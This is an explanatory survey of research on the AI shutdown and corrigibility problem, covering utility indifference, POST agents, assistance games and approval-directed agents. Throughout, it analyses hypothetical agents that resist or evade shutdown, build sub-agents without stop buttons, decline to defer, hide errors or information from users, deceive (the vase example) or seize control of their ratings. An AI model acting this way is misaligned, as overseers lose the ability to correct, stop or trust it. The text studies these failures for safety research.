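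Agents can also fail to prepare for corrections. Holtman calls the balancing-term agent's disregard for future updates bureaucratic blindness. In one version of the car factory simulation, the agent has one chance to spend a step expanding petrol production from 10 cars per step to 16. When the chance comes at step 6, just before people switch the factory to electric cars, the agent with the balancing term takes it and never uses the new machines. It gives up 20 points because it expects to make 6 extra petrol cars in each of the next 19 steps, worth 228 points before discounting. The baseline agent invests only if it can recover the lost points before the update.

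Holtman compares this to how project teams in large organisations commonly plan, as though nobody will cancel the project or change its goals. A team may waste some work this way, but it puts no effort into lobbying managers to keep the project going.

Failing to plan for future updates does more damage when it limits what people can ask for later. In another simulation, the equipment for making electric cars will break permanently at step 10 unless the agent stops production for maintenance at step 3. The agent with the balancing term skips the maintenance because it still plans to build petrol cars until the end. It accepts the update after step 6 and builds electric cars for three steps, but then the equipment breaks and the factory stands idle for the rest of the run. Holtman warns that such an agent could also dismantle any equipment its present goal does not need. People could still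 correct its goal, but it might no longer be able to do what they wanted.

Holtman solves this by adding a penalty to the reward function. The agent loses 10,000 points if the most it could earn under the electric-car function falls below 5, and with this penalty it carries out the maintenance. Designers can add similar penalties for other goals they might want to set later. These penalties work even if the agent knows nothing about people, but the designers have to guess which abilities people will need.

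### Machines without a stop button

Sub-agents, the other agents that an agent builds or sets running, are a harder problem. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes the software that will control the heavy machinery on a construction project. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the agent's shutdown button takes a little extra work. A planner that omits shutdown from its world model counts the extra work but not the benefit, so it leaves this feature out.

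Knowing about the button does not necessarily help. Soares and colleagues examine an agent that has accurate beliefs about the button and whose score is adjusted to make up for a press, much as in Armstrong's method. *U*ₙ scores its ordinary goal, and *U*ₛ scores safe shutdown. If someone presses the button, the agent receives *U*ₛ plus a correction, which equals the *U*ₙ it expects if nobody presses minus the *U*ₛ it expects if someone does. Suppose the project scores 100 on *U*ₙ without the stopping feature and 99 with it, and machinery that keeps running after a press scores −1,000 on *U*ₛ.

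| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction after a press | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the machinery that keeps running, and would do so to save even the slightest effort, however much harm it caused. The correction removes the agent's reasons both to resist a button press and to make sure the press works.

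This agent can even have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it will receive 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin would then have landed heads in every run without a press. The agent's total depends only on how well it does in those runs, so building the arm is worth 10. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, and Holtman's planning world seems to solve it. In that world, a press has no effect and the coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

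Ordering an agent to pass on its stop button at all costs would not be enough. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Holtman expects that penalties for losing flexibility would encourage an agent to build sub-agents it can easily stop or redirect, at least when resources are limited and the future is uncertain. But this argument is informal, and Holtman describes the mathematical problem as largely open. In some competitive situations, an agent may do best by building a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

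### Knowing about shutdown without a preference

Thornley's approach changes the agent's preferences and leaves its knowledge of shutdown intact. The agents in Thornley's 2024 theorem interfere with the shutdown button because they have a preference between being stopped and carrying on. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a complete run up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers making 100 units in ten steps to making 90 in ten steps, but it has no preference between either of these and making 50 units in five steps.

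POST is more robust than making the agent indifferent by balancing its scores. With Armstrong's compensation, a stopped run and a complete run have exactly the same score, so adding one unit to either would make the agent prefer it. Under POST, the extra unit creates no preference, because the two runs still have different lengths.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises its expected score but ignores how its actions affect the probability of each run length. Suppose that in the factory, disabling the button usually works but sometimes fails.

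| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Run lasts 5 steps | 50 | 40 |
| Run lasts 10 steps | 100 | 90 |

The agent would lose 10 units by disabling the button, however long the run lasts, so it leaves the button alone. It predicts that the operator may press the button and that disabling it would make a longer run more likely, but it doesn't count this as an advantage.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents with a reward called DReST, which penalises them for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the experiments in which agents collect coins on small grids and can step on a button to lengthen the run. Cullen and colleagues measure the agents' neutrality as −Σ *p*(*l*) log₂ *p*(*l*), where *p*(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*. With two possible lengths,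 an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. They measure usefulness by dividing the coins an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. The project also applies DReST to language models.

A perfectly neutral agent still delays shutdown half the time when delaying has no downside for it. This may be good evidence that the agent has no preference about how long it runs, but it is undesirable in a machine with an emergency stop. Thornley's argument for safety therefore relies on resistance having some downside for the agent.

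*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and ten in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent that collects every coin it can reach gets the maximum usefulness score but collects only 5.5 coins on average, and the gap widens as the longer run becomes more valuable. The paper compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay. That argument ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Part of the loss is unavoidable for an agent that doesn't extend its own run, but the agent would also perform worse when everyone wanted the run to be longer.

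POST does not give the agent a reason to look after its stop button either. If the button contains parts worth 15 units, the agent dismantles it, because doing so raises its output from 50 to 55 in a short run and from 100 to 105 in a long one. It would also build machinery without a stop button to save effort. However, it would not give up any output to hide that machinery just to make its run last longer, so people might have a better chance of noticing it.

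### Compliance and respect

It is debatable whether an agent that reliably stops respects oversight if it doesn't know what oversight is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it and does. A muzzle would also have kept the dog from eating it, but the dog's response depends on recognising a request, so it can carry over to other objects and other ways of asking.

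Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil. They would rather have a system that never looks for ways to resist. A planner whose world model omits its off-switch can meet this standard, since it has no direct reason to look for ways to resist. But they also say that a system would ideally somehow understand that it may be flawed. A planner with no representation of correction cannot understand this in any way that affects what it does.

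For an emergency stop, reliable compliance is enough, and it may even be better than understanding. People press the button because they think something may be wrong with the agent, possibly its judgement. If the stop worked only when the agent understood and accepted the reason for it, it could fail when the agent's judgement was faulty.

For other kinds of oversight, the right action depends on facts about the overseers. Suppose the factory replaces its stop button with a new one on another wall. Engineers can connect the new button to the interlock without telling the planner. But an agent instructed to maintain the old button will keep doing so unless someone updates the instructions or the agent knows what the button was for. An agent also needs this kind of knowledge to ask for help. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires that an agent never try to cause its shutdown button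 to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops this requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

The knowledge an agent needs to keep people informed can also help it deceive them. In a comment on the online discussion *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It could tell the owner, clear up the pieces without mentioning it, make a weak attempt to hide the evidence, or buy a similar vase and lie about it convincingly. The owner's ratings would fall across the first three options, but the last would get the highest rating because the deception would succeed. An AI with no human model might clear up the pieces because its task was to leave the floor clean. It would have no reason to report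 the accident and couldn't work out how to hide it. To choose to tell the owner, an AI has to know that the owner would want to know, and it could use the same knowledge to work out what to conceal. Christiano argues that the low ratings between honesty and successful deception mark a real boundary, but doubts that training would reliably keep an AI on the honest side.

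## What an assistance game must know about the human

In the designs described so far, the off-switch is safe because the planner ignores it or gains nothing by disabling it. An assistance game gives the machine a positive reason to keep the switch, because a person's decision to use it is evidence about the preferences the machine is trying to serve. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this approach with indifference and ignorance as ways to counter an agent's drive to preserve itself. Assistance games require much more from the human model than the other two approaches do.

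### A goal that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal version, a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both players see the state of the world, *s*, and choose actions, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ. The state and the actions determine the probability of each next state, *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), and both players receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*). The parameter *θ* describes the human's preferences. The human knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a prior, a probability for each value *θ* might have.

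The robot tries to increase the human's reward without adopting the human's wants as its own. If it learns from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it should make them coffee, not want coffee itself.

An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treats the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the human a second decision-maker, who may have a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a human makes two items of office supplies, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.51, and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude only that *θ* is above 0.5, and would make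 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The robot can learn this much from two paperclips only because it has a theory of how preferences lead to actions. With a different theory, it would draw a different conclusion from the same paperclips.

### What asking is worth

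*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not give the human an off-switch. *The Off-Switch Game* adds one and reduces the problem to a single decision. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot is unsure what the action is worth to the human. To compare its choices, it has to represent three things:

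- the preferences the human might have, with a probability for each
- how those preferences lead to the human's choices
- the human's option to switch it off

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A human who always judges correctly would allow the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, asking is worth 0.8(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2*e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*. The machine should ask only if *e* is below 1/3.

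| How the machine models the human | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Always judges correctly | 4 | 8 |
| Errs one time in five | 4 | 5.6 |
| Errs two times in five | 4 | 3.2 |
| Presses the switch at random half the time | 4 | 2 |
| No response in the model | 4 | 4 |

The bottom row shows what happens if designers leave the human's response out of the machine's model. The machine expects the action to go ahead whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to ask or to disable the switch. If asking has any downside, such as a short delay, the machine acts at once. People could still stop it if they noticed the action in time, but it would give them no warning. A designer who wanted the machine to ask would have to keep the human's choices in its model as evidence, even if the stop itself had no effect in the planning world.

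Modeling the human as random, as in the row above, is more dangerous than leaving the human out. The machine's model then includes the chance of being stopped but no connection between the stop and the action's value, so the machine would give up as much as 2 points to bypass the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that, in general, if the human presses the switch with a fixed probability, asking can never be worth more than the better of acting and being off, because it gives a mixture of the two. The paper compares such a stop to a lightning strike.

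When the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the paper gives an exact formula for the advantage of asking:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π′*] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, and *π′* is the rate at which this probability rises with the value. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's own best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the human overruled it at random. Asking is worthwhile when the machine is uncertain enough, and the human's choices follow value closely enough, for the benefit of asking to outweigh this loss. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool meets neither condition. The car has little uncertainty about where to go, and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible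 to give the toddler a stop button.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine with no information about what people want cannot pick a good action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

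### A small chance of a wrong answer

A confident machine has little to gain by asking, so even rare human errors can make it stop asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob should book without asking once *e* is above about 1.2%. With a range of −40 to 60, booking would be worth 10 and asking 18 − 26*e*, so Rob should ask unless Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

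Neth thinks it very plausible that advanced AI systems will allow for some error of this kind. The systems may mishear people, and people sometimes answer strategically or lie about what they want, even to themselves.

A machine that has a reason to learn from a human may still have no reason to obey. If Alice errs 2% of the time, following her answer is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth points out that the usual argument for deference treats these two options as the same. The argument relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but an agent that defers also gives up the option of ignoring what it learns.

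Some machines might not seek the information. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it if its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or if it doubts its own reasoning. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so Neth thinks a sophisticated agent would have such doubts.

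Designers could try to hard-wire the machine to believe that people never send misleading signals. This would be another deliberate omission, of human error instead of human control. Neth doubts this would work. A system with this belief would do badly at many tasks that involve people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so companies would be unlikely to give it important work. An inaccurate picture of human psychology can also by itself make a system fail to defer to people.

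Neth accepts that it is sensible for Rob to overrule a person who is probably mistaken, provided Rob's prior is sensible. But assistance games were supposed to spare designers from having to get the machine's goal right in advance, and now they have to get its prior right instead. If Rob were confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, it might go ahead without asking, as it did with the hotel.

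None of this shows that assistance-game agents would often refuse to defer. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of serious harm, the machine asks unless the human is wrong a third of the time. Neth argues only that deference isn't guaranteed. It can be proved under strong assumptions about the machine and its access to human preferences, but those assumptions may not fit real systems. Much less can be proved from weaker assumptions that fit more systems.

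### Errors that the machine cannot see

A machine can also be confident because its designers made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the human's preference parameter *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 if *θ* is 0 and −50 if it is 1, and a safe action is always worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which makes the risky action seem worth 2 if *θ* is 0 and 54 if it is 1. The faulty machine prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing the human tells it about *θ* changes its choice.

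Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. The faulty machine treats the instruction as information about *θ*, which it doesn't need, and carries on. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and *θ* is 1, and these cases lower the human's overall average by 2.5 points. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2 points, nothing the human could say would make the average positive.

If the designers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown instructions, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working machine produces 1 point and a faulty one produces 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid situations where people can shut it down, it will do so, and the average is negative again. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small enough to verify, can override the rest of the system, and gives the system no incentive to remove it. Holtman's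 safety interlock and the ranked reward functions in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* separate safety from the task in a similar way.

A trial period can miss such errors too. Carey considers a machine that obeys all orders at first and starts making its own decisions only if it has predicted those orders accurately. Suppose it cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It correctly predicts that the human will always choose this action, passes the test, and then always performs the bad version. If the good version was shutting down, the machine will permanently ignore shutdown instructions.

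### When the machine has learned enough

If the machine asks people because it is uncertain, it may stop asking once it has learned what it needs. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a machine that expects to reach this point already has a reason to resist shutdown.

For example, a machine is making paperclips when it sees its programmers approach the off-switch. It concludes that people want either red or yellow staples, and assigns each a probability of one half. Making the right kind is worth 100, the wrong kind nothing, and half of each 50. If the machine shuts down, people will make the right kind themselves, less efficiently, for a value of 60. Shutdown is the best of these options. But the machine could instead prevent the shutdown, find out which colour people want, and make the right staples for a value of 100. If finding out reduces that value by less than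 40, the machine has a reason to resist.

Designers might try to prevent this by making it impossible for the machine to learn people's preferences by observation. According to Arbital, this would also remove the machine's reason to accept shutdown. The machine accepts shutdown because it expects people to act on their true preferences, and if they do, their actions reveal those preferences. If people's actions had nothing to do with their preferences, the machine would settle on the best average of its remaining guesses and pursue that as a fixed goal.

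Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange on this argument between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both founding papers on assistance games. Russell replies that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better one. Even if they had ruled out people's exact preferences, the machine might still find a goal that gives people 99.9% of what they could have had. Russell adds that continuing to observe is also an action, so unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should propose it and let people refuse. They may know, for instance, that the machine is blocking a railway line.

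Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any rule people now know how to write for learning human values would settle on values so far from the real ones that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about. Astral Codex Ten sees the central question as whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

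People need an off switch mainly when the machine's model is wrong. If the model were correct, a fully informed machine would resist shutdown only when shutdown was a mistake, and people would hardly need the switch. Carey's example of a sign error shows that one small fault is enough to make further evidence useless. Russell's point about asking permission to observe also assumes that the machine has no better way to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* concedes that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, use that source, and only then decide whether to act.

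### When the human and the machine know different things

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) lets each player know something the other does not. In its example, an assistant has written code to delete files from a user's computer. Only the user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely.

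| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, even though the user gives the same answers as before. The user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, yet the best strategy sometimes gives the user no chance to refuse.

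Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if the user sees only the first digit. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant should run the harmless type of code without asking. The user can then block the one disastrous combination while allowing all the others, which wouldn't be possible if the assistant also asked about the harmless type. Letting the assistant and user exchange a limited number of messages can also reduce how often the assistant asks. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always asking is again among the best strategies.

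Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown to increase the user's payoff can still be a concern, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the user cares about. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. These include that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Because of the second condition, the agent's model of the human has to cover what people see as well as what they want.

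This knowledge gives even a well-meaning assistant reasons to control what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies actions that give a person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would. Sometimes an assistant has no reason to interfere in this way. In one example, a program installation might fail, and the best assistant turns error messages on so that the user can see the result. Training on human approval, by contrast, can reward an assistant for hiding errors. But the paper also identifies three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

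The first arises when the assistant knows something it cannot say. For example, a user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the user's other software. If it can't send a message, its best option is to hide the incompatible versions. A user who knows it does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything in this way if it can send unlimited messages without penalty.

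An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone wants. Suppose a user must choose between two computers, both designed for work on ordinary processors, and the assistant is trying to learn whether the user prefers machines with graphics processors. It can make one computer look like a graphics machine and watch which the user picks. This looks much more like deception than hiding incompatible software does. The assistant has no reason to do it if the user can simply state a preference.

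The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two command options, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error in which people are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value is larger. A user who reads the manual sometimes learns that the difference is only 1, and then often chooses wrongly, whereas one who reads only the summary always expects a difference of 4. The average result is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual. A more detailed model of people's mistakes could therefore give an assistant more reasons to manage the information they receive, even if the assistant never touches the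 off-switch.

### The human models in recent assistance games

Until recently, most assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, but it can't see the plan. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to build little or nothing because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to search through possible futures.

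Laidlaw and colleagues trained and tested the assistant with a human model that had learned by imitation. On houses the assistant had not seen in training, this simulated person working alone completed about 71% of the plan with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the simulated person needed only 158 actions. The researchers also compared human models and found that the best ones combined imitation with a search for good moves. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

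The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant with a learned human model can accept a correction to its work. But it did not test whether the assistant would accept a shutdown, because the player could only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing.

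Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a correction can fail because the machine has the wrong model of why people act. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks and have already stacked two. The human wants either a low structure, which needs the next block at the side, or a tall one, which allows the next block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the human acts like an expert working alone, who would choose either position equally often when building the tall structure. If the robot initially assigns probability *b* to the human wanting the low structure, seeing the human place a block at the side raises that probability to 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

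If *b* is 0.2, the new belief is only 1/3, so the robot completes the tall structure. The robot does the same if the human puts the block on top instead. Whenever *b* starts below 1/3, no move by the human would make the robot build the low structure. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational one.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that the human chooses each move partly for what the robot will infer from it. A human who wanted the tall structure would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot now infers from a block at the side that the human wants the low one. The human regains control without any change to the blocks, the goals or the robot's starting belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot with this assumption responds better to people even if they aren't trying to teach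 it. Earlier research warned, however, that such a robot might be more sensitive to errors in its model of the human.

Other recent work makes different assumptions about how people choose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for people who reason imperfectly and for options they cannot rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts with a simpler human, who values everything on a single scale and makes random errors, and it assumes the machine knows how large those errors tend to be. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant tracks a person's changing beliefs and mental limits to predict what they will do next, and it treats the mental effort of receiving help as a drawback.

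*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that plays the same game with a human many times. The human follows some rule that turns a private preference into an action, and the assistant sees only the action. The paper measures the two players' joint performance by how far their reward falls short of a benchmark.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to conversation. Its assistant asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve its help by more than enough to outweigh the burden on the user. Users can set the size of this burden, which includes the effort of reading a question and writing a reply. The assistant predicts their answers with a user model that deliberately differs from the simulated user in the tests, because a real assistant would never have an exact model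 of the person it was helping.

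## How much about people enters through approval and feedback

An assistance game gives the machine an explicit model of the person it serves. Most training does not, but information about people still reaches the system through feedback.

| Training signal | What it shows about people | Where the information ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | What they do and, indirectly, what they want | The policy, or a reward function with a model of human error |
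| Comparisons of outputs | Which results they prefer | A reward model, then the policy |
| Approval of single steps | How they think the work should proceed | A reward model and the policy, or a planner that predicts approval |
| Automatic checks of results | Only what designers put into the check | The policy, mostly as skill at the task |

A system that only copies demonstrations repeats people's mistakes. To do better, it has to work out what they were trying to do. Someone who keeps missing the gym may dislike exercise, or may want to go but oversleep, and a system needs some model of how people make decisions to tell which. In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that existing techniques assumed people act optimally, which is clearly false, and that specifying all their biases by hand would be hard. Shah's project therefore tried to learn the biases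 from data.

Comparisons are easier to collect. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI used them on a large scale for its language model InstructGPT. People ranked pairs of outputs, and a reward model learned from the rankings to score outputs. OpenAI then trained the language model further to produce outputs that scored highly. In the usual method, if outputs A and B have scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. The scores therefore predict people's choices, and they rise with anything that sways those choices, including flattery.

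*The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives exact definitions of outcome and process supervision. With outcome supervision, the learner sees every step of a piece of work but gets feedback only on the result. With process supervision, it also gets a label for each step, 1 if the step is valid and 0 if not. Designers can also label only every *k*th step. When people supply the labels, a process reward model learns to predict what they consider a sound way of working. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, process supervision works substantially better than outcome supervision, even though turning a judgement into a number discards the annotator's reasons.

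An automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution, reveals very little about people. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such checks are hard to game if the checking program is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Process reward models do show this, but they can be biased, and a system can learn to exploit them.

### Agents that choose what an overseer would approve of

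Approval can also guide a planner directly. In 2014, Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, Arthur, with an overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could see better ones. Its decisions are limited by Hugh's abilities as well as its own.

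Arthur can't do this without a model of Hugh, although the model can be crude. Christiano expects even a weak reasoner to learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. According to an article on Arbital, a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to avoid the worst errors, such as killing someone. Arthur also doesn't have to run a copy of Hugh's mind, according to a reply in the online discussion *Recent AI safety work*. But Arthur leaves the off-switch alone because it predicts that Hugh would disapprove of disabling it, and it could not predict this if it knew nothing about Hugh.

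Arthur may also need to know what Hugh knows. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has one of 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rated the detour 0.995 whenever the bridge was sound, its expected rating would be about 0.995, and Arthur would take it. To choose ratings like these, Hugh has to understand which risks Arthur is considering.

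Christiano argues that Arthur has no direct reason to manipulate the ratings. Suppose Hugh would rate flattery 0.5 and honest work 0.6, but flattery would put him in a mood to add 0.2 to every rating. An agent maximizing the rating Hugh actually enters would choose flattery, which gets 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur instead compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same mood. Honest work is 0.1 ahead in either mood, so Arthur chooses it. For this to work, Hugh must sometimes rate actions that Arthur didn't take. Christiano also concedes that a takeover could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Arthur expects to seize control of the ratings and reward the actions that led to the takeover, those actions already have a high expected rating.

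### How many bits a useful system needs

Shah has a more general argument that useful systems will contain information about people:

1. Most of what a capable system could do is useless or harmful, so picking out the behaviour people want takes many bits of information.
2. What makes behaviour wanted is what people want, so those bits are information about people.
3. A system that lacks them is therefore less useful.

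A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, and so does a comparison of two outputs. If one in a million possible transit designs would suit a city, finding it takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Picking out the design would therefore take at least 20 answers or comparisons.

The argument is weakest for tasks with exact specifications. The rules of Go are short, and a program can score any finished game, so a system can learn by playing against itself. Playing well takes a lot of information, but nearly all of it is about Go. The same is true of theorem proving, where a program can check each proof. Shah accepts that systems can do some scientific work without modelling people, and gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example.

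Self-play works less well when the task includes people. *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish “Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them”* (2019), a news item from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes tests of whether agents trained with copies of themselves could work with human players. The tests used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players have to coordinate in a kitchen. The researchers found that modelling people was important, and that even a naive human model brought a significant improvement.

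*Thoughts on Human Models* points out that it isn't obvious how to turn a superb theorem prover into a better future. To write an exact specification, someone has to translate what people need into problems the prover can solve. Kumar and Garrabrant want people, or systems that don't model people, to do this. The 20 bits about the city would then be used to write the specification. Shah's argument shows that information about people has to enter somewhere between the wish and the result, but for some tasks it can stay outside the machine.

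### Judging the work as well as the result

In a February 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Shah began by claiming that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and hardly at all on the source of its feedback. One of their examples was iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI on the work of people who break hard problems into parts with the help of earlier AIs. Shah thought this could produce an excellent physics system that knew little about people.

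Garrabrant replied that people also oversee the work in this scheme, and that their oversight brings in the richness of human judgement even if the task is pure physics. Shah agreed, saying that feedback on results can be largely independent of people, but feedback on the process cannot, unless there is some correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on human judges. In Shah's made-up example, process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% to a sales system, which has to model customers anyway.

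This creates a dilemma because judging the process is also a safety measure. A system trained only on results can get them in ways that nobody has examined. Garrabrant guessed that supporters of iterated amplification would lose their enthusiasm for it without feedback on the process, and Shah expected to lose enthusiasm too. For physics, then, designers can keep out most information about people or have people check how the system reasons, but doing both is hard.

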